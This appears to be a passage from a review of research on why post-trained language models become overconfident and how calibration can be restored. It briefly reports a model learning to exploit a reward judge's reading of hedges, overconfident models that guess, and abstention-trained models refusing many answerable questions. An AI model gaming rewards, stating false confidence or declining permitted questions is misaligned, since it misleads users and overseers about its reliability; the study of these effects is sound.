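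Suppose that on a large group of questions, a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70%, counting all wordings of that answer together, and the answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this confidence is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. If the model scaled down every wording of that answer until they totalled 60%, and scaled up everything else to match, this part of the loss would fall to about 0.673 without the model learning any new facts.

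Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of the wording $z$ in reply to the question $x$, and let $c$ be the total probability of the model's favourite meaning. Consider every adjustment of the form

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the favourite meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

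where $\tau$ may be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. The model's confidence in meanings is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its average loss.

The rest of the explanation is less secure. It assumes that pre-training will produce any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. It also assumes that, before writing the first word, the network has some internal estimate of which meaning it will probably express. Without that estimate, it could not scale down the right wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs for these two steps, but they tested the second by training small add-on networks on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to predict, from the question alone, how each model's own answers would be distributed. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

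Reward-based training has a different optimum. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the favourite answer, $a$ the share of such questions on which it is right, and $b$ the lower share on which the alternative is right. Leaving out terms that do not depend on $\pi$, the two objectives are:

$$\text{average loss} = -a \ln \pi - (1-a)\ln(1-\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{average reward} = a\pi + b(1-\pi)$$

The loss is lowest when $\pi = a$, which is calibration. The reward keeps rising until $\pi = 1$, because the model loses some expected reward whenever it gives the less likely answer. If the more likely answer is right 60% of the time, the model gets the most expected reward by always giving that answer.

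RLHF and DPO soften this effect by keeping the model close to the version it started from, and a setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly they do so. In the standard formulation, if one answer has a reward $\Delta$ higher than another, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds in favor of that answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An answer that began at 60% against a single alternative would end at about 92%, even if the reward had nothing to do with correctness.

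Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same damage from it. Developers use both supervised fine-tuning and preference training to make models harmless. According to the theory, preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers could inflate confidence, but imitating written refusals should not. However, this argument applies only to questions like those in the training data, and a model trained on a narrow set of refusals may still lose calibration on trivia for other reasons.

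### What happens at each stage of training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all of the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

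The exceptions show that factors other than preference training can also disturb calibration. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. The theory predicts miscalibration here, because the model can't anticipate its answer before it has worked through the problem. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one.

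The most useful comparison for the second view covers three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The fine-tuned versions belong to the Zephyr family, whose preference data came from UltraFeedback, a collection that rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not harmlessness. The data may well include some refusals, but nobody designed this training to make the model safe, and it still damaged calibration.

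*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared. It attributes the problem to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that could be correct.

Supervised fine-tuning may contribute more to overconfidence than these results suggest. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. So the evidence better supports the claim that overconfidence can arise without harmlessness data than the claim that it comes only from preference training.

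### Reward models that mark down doubt

The argument from rewards would hold even if raters had no opinion about confident language, but there is evidence that they do have one and that reward models learn it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score the openings of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged −1.86.

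A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to drop its hedges. It would not learn to add emphatic openings, which also scored well below plain ones. But plain statements already sound sure to most readers, so a model that only stops hedging will sound more confident.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. These differences are small compared with the gap in scores, and raters may have disliked something else about the hedged answers, such as a lack of content. The data supports a mild human bias, which the reward model may have amplified.

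One of the four datasets used to train this reward model was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection, which includes harmlessness comparisons. The experiment can't rule out that these comparisons contribute to the penalty. But it is evidence against the idea that they teach a general preference for caution, because a reward model with that preference should have scored hedges higher.

The finished models behaved as expected from the scores. Zhou and colleagues compared three members of OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The same reversal appeared between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The researchers also tested nine deployed models, mostly with prompts that explicitly asked for a level of certainty. On average, 20% of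 the answers contained emphatic phrases and 14% contained hedges. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but greatly overstated it.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high numbers. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to the end of each answer. When two copies of the same good answer differed only in this score, ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the unconfident copy higher 89 times. For two copies of the same bad answer, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

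The bias often outweighed answer quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM ranked the better answer first in 2,737 cases and the worse one first in 231. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better one a low confidence score, ArmoRM ranked the worse answer first in 1,754 of 2,952 cases. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker version of the same bias.

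It is less clear how much this bias affects finished models. Leng and colleagues write that calibration was worse after ordinary RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But across the 24 comparisons in their results table (two models, six datasets and two prompt styles), the ECE of stated confidence rose in 11 and fell in 13. This is partly because accuracy often improved, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its stated confidence stays the same.

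Another reason may be that ordinary RLHF prompts do not ask for a confidence score, so there is seldom a high one for the reward model to favour. In a variation on the experiment, the researchers added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the biased reward model, and ECE rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons. The bias is real, but it probably does most harm when the reward model scores text that contains explicit statements of confidence.

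### When every answer is the same

Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, which affects any method that estimates confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. If ten attempts produce the same answer, the estimated confidence is 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often a model gives similar answers every time it is asked the same question. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and grouped the answers that shared enough of their text. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. On all 790 questions, the post-trained model's share was 40%. For the questions with only one group, the spread of answers could not distinguish right from wrong (AUROC 0.5),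 and a measure based on token probabilities did slightly better (0.603).

To find the stage responsible, Liu tested two families of models that have public checkpoints from each stage.

| Stage | Zephyr: one group only | Zephyr: average groups | Tulu 3: one group only | Tulu 3: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
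| After preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning does not. The Zephyr figures support this only weakly. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is five questions out of 200, and the average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at both stages. In Tulu 3, whose last stage combined DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, one question out of 200 collapsed. The final model's variety did not differ significantly from the base model's, because the last stage had restored most of what supervised fine-tuning removed.

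So preference training does not always make answers uniform, and how much variety a model loses depends more on the training recipe than on which method it nominally uses. The two families also offer weak evidence against blaming safety data. Zephyr lost more variety than Tulu 3, even though Tulu 3's training data included large collections of safety prompts and Zephyr's preference data did not. The evidence is weak because the recipes differ in many other ways.

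Liu could not say whether supervised or preference training was responsible for the much larger figures for Qwen, because its developers have not published a checkpoint from between the two stages. Answer length also made a large difference. On 50 questions, the share with only one group was 32% when Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens and 8% when he allowed 200. Some of the apparent collapse therefore comes from comparing short texts, which have less room to differ.

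### Points for guessing

Another incentive to sound sure comes from the way developers test their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse, and it is better even with a 1% chance of being right. Developers who choose between training recipes by benchmark scores will tend to select models that guess.

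Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then has an average score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would cost three points, and a model would gain from abstaining whenever it was less than 75% likely to be right.

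Developers apply the same scoring rule in training when they use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A correct solution earns a reward of one and everything else earns zero, so admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong answer. Checkable tasks are a good test of the second view because mathematics problems contain no harmful requests and the reward doesn't depend on a human preference for confident language.

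Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied much less between answers.

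The team's main measure of overconfidence counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training on programming problems raised the overconfidence measure on all three programming benchmarks the team used.

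Other figures in the same results look better for the training:

| Averages over five mathematics benchmarks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |

Overall calibration improved on both channels, because accuracy rose by more than ten points while confidence had little room to rise. Overconfidence in the model's stated percentages also fell. Under the formula Ma and colleagues give, overconfidence can never exceed the ECE, but in their results it often does, probably because they averaged only over the overconfident answers. If so, the trained model had a wider gap between confidence and accuracy where it was overconfident, even though its confidence matched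 its accuracy better across all its answers.

Ma and colleagues also argue that this follows mathematically from the reward. They state that without a term to encourage variety, any optimal model would put all of its probability on a single correct solution. This claim is too strong, since a model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would get the same reward. However, the reward does discourage giving any probability to a second answer when the first is more likely to be right, as in the 60% example above.

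The experiment shows that further training without any harmlessness data can raise token-level confidence and make it less informative. However, Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's ordinary post-training. All of the tests were on mathematics or programming, so the results don't show how the further training changes confidence on trivia.

### How often current models guess

The leading commercial models all receive a great deal of safety training. If that training made models generally hesitant, these models should rarely guess at facts they do not know. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures such guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

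In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, some leading models guessed far more often than others when they lacked a fact, although all of them refuse many dangerous requests. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training reliably makes models decline questions they can't answer. Developers' other choices probably have a large influence on guessing.

The comparison can't identify those choices. The developers use different training data and rewards, and none has released a version of its model without safety training. Any of these models might have guessed more often or less often without it.

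A model with a low hallucination rate may have a good sense of what it knows, or it may habitually decline questions it could have answered. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how many false statements a user will see. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes 50 false statements, and its hallucination rate is 50%. A model that answers 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest also makes 50 false statements, but its rate is 10%.

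## The view that only the report changes and can be corrected

On the third view, post-training changes only how an overconfident assistant reports its confidence. The network still contains information that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high has a similar fault, since it still ranks days correctly by temperature and subtracting ten degrees fixes it. If this view is right, discrimination should survive post-training better than calibration does, and a correction should work without teaching the model any new facts.

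### Evidence that models track their own limits

The view first needs evidence that a model has information about whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for this information in Anthropic's base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

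The same predictor, trained only on trivia, reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing stories. It was often poorly calibrated on these other tasks, usually because it was underconfident. To check whether such a predictor just learns which questions are hard for any model, the team compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

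Assistants also seem to have information that they don't act on. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), models that reason in writing often detect that a question lacks a necessary premise, then invent an assumption and answer confidently anyway. A two-sentence instruction permitting them to abstain changes this behaviour markedly. Since the instruction contains no facts about the question, the models must already have been able to detect the gap. This is weaker evidence about trivia, because detecting that a problem omits a number is probably easier than detecting a gap in one's own memory.

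Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving an identical answer into the user's message lowers a model's confidence in it. This also supports the view that only the report changes, because it means part of the overconfidence depends on how one asks.

### One temperature for a helpful and harmless model

Kadavath and colleagues also ran the early test closest to the question of harmlessness training. They measured the calibration of an assistant trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same method as Bai, Jones and colleagues. The assistant looked badly miscalibrated on three evaluations, but a standard correction called temperature scaling, with the same setting for all three, removed most of the miscalibration.

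Temperature scaling works on the scores that a network computes before it produces probabilities. If option $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together, and a lower one pushes them further apart. Researchers usually pick the temperature that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers, then use it on new questions.

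Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. Temperature scaling raises the odds to the power $1/T$. At $T = 2.5$, the temperature Kadavath and colleagues used, the odds become $19^{0.4}$, or about 3.2 to 1, and the probability of "yes" falls to 76%. The same scaling lowers 99% to 86% and 60% to 54%. If the model was right on 76% of the questions where it reported 95%, it is now calibrated on those questions. It still answers "yes", and its accuracy is unchanged.

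With two options, the questions also keep their order from most to least confident, so AUROC stays the same. The order can change a little when there are more options, because the new top probability depends on how the model spread the remaining probability among the other options.

The success of a single temperature suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities in a regular way, because a single temperature could not have corrected many other kinds of distortion. If RLHF had multiplied the logarithm of every odds ratio by 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. If it had instead multiplied the odds of the model's most probable answer by 7.4, as in the earlier example of a reward advantage, an answer at 60% would rise to 92%, and one at 80% would rise to 97%. The temperature that brings 92% back to 60% is about 5.9, but it would bring 97% down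 to 64%, below the original 80%. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

The repair also needed a temperature above 1, which means the helpful and harmless model had been overconfident. If harmlessness training generally made token probabilities underconfident, the repair should have needed a temperature below 1.

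However, this was a quick experiment within a paper about base models, and it reported only calibration curves, without error figures. The team didn't test a model trained only for helpfulness, so the experiment can't separate the effects of harmlessness data from those of helpfulness data. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022.

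### Miscalibrated probabilities that still predict correctness

In a larger study, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether chat models' probabilities remain useful even when they are miscalibrated. They gave 14 models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, each with two versions of the prompt, and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident.

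They illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination with a model that has 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. It is miscalibrated, but anyone who knows the pattern can pick out all its mistakes. Real models were less tidy:

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
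| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

For the ten most accurate models, the probabilities predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. For the other four, this was true in only 20 of 40. Accuracy correlated with discrimination (0.83), but not significantly with calibration error. So we can expect a more accurate model's confidence to be a better guide to its mistakes, but not necessarily to be better calibrated.

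Plaut and colleagues also used the probabilities to decide when the models should abstain. They gave the models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. Abstaining below a confidence threshold chosen with only 20 labelled questions substantially improved the scores.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. For the stronger models, the claim that the information survives is well supported. But the study included no base models, so it can't show how much discrimination the chat models had before post-training. An AUROC of 0.82 could match the base model's or be considerably lower. Ma and colleagues measured a fall in AUROC during reinforcement learning, so some loss can occur.

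### Whether earlier studies overestimated the damage

Comparing a model before and after tuning avoids that problem. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B and argued that the damage to calibration may be smaller than earlier work suggested. They object to token probabilities because these mix doubt about the answer with variation in wording. Post-training may add to this variation by making replies wordier, and a model that is certain of an answer may still vary the supporting facts it includes.

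Their alternative is to sample ten replies to a question and have another model, GPT-4o mini, rate how well they agree as answers. The average agreement is the score the model should expect for its reply if its samples are a fair guide to the truth. Comparing this average with the reply's agreement with the reference answer gives a version of the ECE that also works when answers are partly right.

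Tian and colleagues found that tuning raised token-level ECE by 0.1 to 0.2 on three datasets. Wang and Holmes later found a much smaller deterioration on the same datasets, except on TruthfulQA, the only one where tuning significantly improved the answers. When they let models answer only the questions where confidence was highest, performance stayed about the same or improved after tuning, whereas Tian and colleagues had found that it consistently got worse.

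This supports the third view, but the difference may come from the model more than from the measure. Tian and colleagues published in 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed. Among the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 70B also worsened the least on token-level ECE. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* left out the official assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was already decent. Nakkiran and colleagues, who also compared the meanings of sampled answers, still found many post-trained models overconfident. Llama 3.1's calibration probably worsened less than that of most models, whichever measure one uses.

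### Retraining the model to restore calibration

If the information is still there, further training should be able to bring it out. The simplest approach is to go back to the prediction loss of pre-training, which rewards accurate probabilities, after preference training has finished. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tried this on four models that had been through RLHF or DPO. The method, called calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The team compared it with temperature scaling on new questions from the same three datasets and on a science exam that was not in the training data. These are the calibration errors:

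| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New exam: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the familiar datasets, a single temperature removed between about 40% and 60% of the error, and fine-tuning always did better. On the new exam, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for two models and much worse for the other two. For OLMo 2, it removed only about an eighth of the error. So a temperature that suits one exam may not suit another, and the near-complete repair that Kadavath and colleagues saw with a single temperature doesn't extend to every model.

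Fine-tuning also slightly raised accuracy in all four models, which the team explains with a theory of two regimes. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error, which is 60% in their illustration. Below it, in what they call the calibratable regime, training can perfect a model's calibration without reducing its accuracy. Above it, a model can be perfectly calibrated only if its accuracy falls. Models that have just been through preference training seem to be below the threshold.

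To push a model above it, the team trained on the questions as well as the answers and added a penalty for miscalibration. The Llama model's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but its calibration error fell only to 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the gentler method. When they trained only for calibration, with no reward for right answers, the model moved towards random guessing, with near-zero calibration error and 25% accuracy.

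It is unclear how far the trade-off extends, because the threshold exists by definition and the team does not say where it lies for any real network. A model that is right 83% of the time and always reports 83% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so the limit can't apply to every way of reporting confidence. It is better understood as the difficulty of using one set of probabilities both to pick answers and to show how reliable they are.

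In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods more directly. They started from the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning, and trained three copies on identical data from seven tasks, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and one with DPO. For tasks with fixed labels, they used the probability of the label as the measure of confidence. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

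| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Only supervised fine-tuning restored calibration, and it also improved discrimination, which temperature scaling could not have done. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE because accuracy rose, although the paper's abstract describes them as degrading the reliability of confidence. DPO did reduce AUROC.

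Fine-tuning on the original solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions written by the model itself raised it to 94.6%. This result favors using the model's own text to repair confidence at the end of training.

Xie and colleagues also show how correcting a model's confidence helps a system that relies on it. Their test system looked up documents for a trivia question only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%, because most of the model's confidence values were close to zero or one. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy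 gain from looking up all of them.

These tests used the same seven tasks as the training. The results are strong evidence that training can correct a model's confidence on familiar kinds of question, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Training on stated confidence

Most users never see token probabilities, so a correction only helps them if it changes what the model writes. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence more accurately as a percentage. They sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. They set the target confidence to the model's accuracy on questions with that level of agreement, with a little random noise. They used the model's most common answer as the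 target answer, whether or not it was correct.

After training on a mix of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, the model did much better on new questions of the same kinds. The gains were smaller in fields outside the training data:

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
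| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), not in training | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), not in training | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), not in training | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the model's stated confidence became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This is among the best evidence for the third view. On school mathematics, stated confidence had been almost no better than chance at making this distinction, although the agreement between the model's samples evidently contained the information to do so.

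Agreement between samples overstated accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues used it as the target without first converting it to accuracy, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers just as well, but its ECE on the three familiar datasets was between 0.23 and 0.40. Good calibration therefore required an outside check on which answers were right.

Discrimination improved in all three new fields, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The original model was already fairly well calibrated there, and training that lowers confidence overall can make such a model underconfident. Anyone who applies this repair needs to check it on the kind of question users will ask.

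Another of their results fits less well with the idea of a single intact signal. They trained a separate copy of the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Neither this copy nor the one trained to state percentages got better at the other's task. If both tasks drew on the same internal estimate, training on one should have helped with the other. Training on both together did improve the stated percentages, for example raising AUROC to 0.79 and lowering ECE to 0.15 on the medical questions. But joint training made a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, worse at choosing between questions.

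### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Reinforcement learning usually harms calibration because its rewards favour guessing, so another repair is to change the rewards. Developers can penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, so that a model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above a chosen threshold. The drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, is that each penalty builds one threshold into the model. A hospital and a quiz app would generally need separately trained versions.

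Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes training a large open-weight model with such a reward. A right answer to a factual question earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The model rarely abstained at first, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on examples taken from an earlier version's replies. About two thirds of these examples were abstentions. For reinforcement learning, the team chose questions that the model sometimes answered and sometimes abstained from answering. These questions made up only about 3% of the training mix.

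During training, the model made confident errors on held-out questions less often, while its accuracy on questions it had previously known stayed roughly stable. Training also made abstention more robust to longer reasoning. Among questions on which the model abstained after a little reasoning, the share it answered wrongly when it reasoned for longer fell from 41% before training to 12% afterwards. Reflection describes the effect in line with the third view, saying that calibration training changes when the model answers but leaves its knowledge unchanged.

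Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid a fixed threshold. They first stated a different threshold in each prompt, with a matching penalty for wrong answers, but the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too much even when that penalty was zero.

Their second method worked better. The model gives an answer along with a confidence $p$, and its reward is $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is $q$, the average reward is

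$$q(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2$$

The model's expected reward is highest when $p = q$, meaning that it reports its true chance of success. A user can then choose any confidence threshold and ignore the answers below it without retraining the model.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems alone. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its calibration error was similar to that of much larger models of the time, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. This suggests that the skill can transfer from mathematics to facts. But a model that is usually wrong can get a low calibration error by always reporting low confidence, so the result would be stronger evidence alongside a measure of discrimination.

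*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark about the video game Minecraft, gives a less favourable result. It has 700 answerable questions about features documented by March 2025 and 300 unanswerable ones about features documented later. The models could consult passages from the earlier version of the game's wiki. Among the 27 main models tested, larger open-weight models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at indicating when they lacked an answer. In token probabilities, by contrast, Plaut and colleagues found that discrimination improves with accuracy. This difference is what one would expect if models do not act on the information they have.

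Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Most of its abstentions on this benchmark were therefore mistakes, with roughly 395 on answerable questions and 268 on unanswerable ones.

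All three models ended up on or near the best trade-off that the ordinary models had already achieved between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, and none clearly improved on it. They abstained more readily but were no better at distinguishing when to abstain. Three small models are not enough to reject the approach, and Reflection's results on known questions look better. Still, the three models' results show why a higher rate of correct abstention is not enough to demonstrate a repair.

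### What a correction cannot restore

A correction that uses only the model's confidence can't distinguish between answers with the same confidence. If a right answer and a wrong one both have 99% confidence, temperature scaling can only lower both to the same number, such as 86%. The same limit applies when a model gives the same answer every time, as Qwen3-14B often did in Liu's tests. If post-training has removed information from the output that separated right answers from wrong ones, these methods can't restore it.

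Retraining can sometimes recover this information, as the gains in AUROC from supervised fine-tuning and from training on stated confidence show. The network either still had the information or learned it from the new examples, and AUROC alone isn't enough to determine which. A developer also has to decide whether to do this training before or after safety training, which might partly undo it if done second.

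Temperature scaling does not correct hedges. It changes a number that a program reads after the model has computed it, so a reply that says "definitely" will still say "definitely". Raising the temperature while the model writes would not help either, because it makes every word choice more random, including the choice of hedges, without making the hedges better reflect the chance of being right. Training a model to state better percentages on request might not change how it words its answers when nobody asks for a number.

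Rewarding the hedges themselves is possible but easy to get wrong. Reflection first used a five-level reward that was highest for a confident right answer, somewhat lower for a hedged right answer, and lowest for a confident wrong answer. The judge assigning the rewards had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The team dropped the scheme and instead counted hedged answers as abstentions. It gave these answers partial credit because it worried that punishing hedges as errors might teach the model to refuse in other tasks, where a tentative answer is more useful than none.

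## What happens when safety training alone is added or removed

Most of the evidence for these three views comes from models that differ in far more than their safety training. A few studies come close to varying only that training, but most of them counted refusals or words of doubt and did not measure calibration.

### Why a chat model and its base model are a poor comparison

A chat model differs from its base model in all of its post-training, and often in how researchers format the questions. The effects of these differences can cancel out, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much the safety data contributed. Suppose a chat model declines to answer trivia questions 3 percentage points more often than its base model. The safety data might have added all 3 points, added 8 while the rest of the training removed 5, or removed 2 while the rest added 5.

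Testing a model after each stage of training gives only weak evidence about safety training alone, because each stage can mix safety data with much else. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, followed one of them, OLMo-32B, through its training stages. The model refused more often as training progressed, but the answers it still gave were no less accurate. Across models, the average accuracy score on sensitive questions was about 0.48 for base models, 0.64 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 after DPO. The paper concludes that training suppresses what models say on these subjects without erasing what they know. Because the questions are sensitive ones, the results are also weak evidence about trivia.

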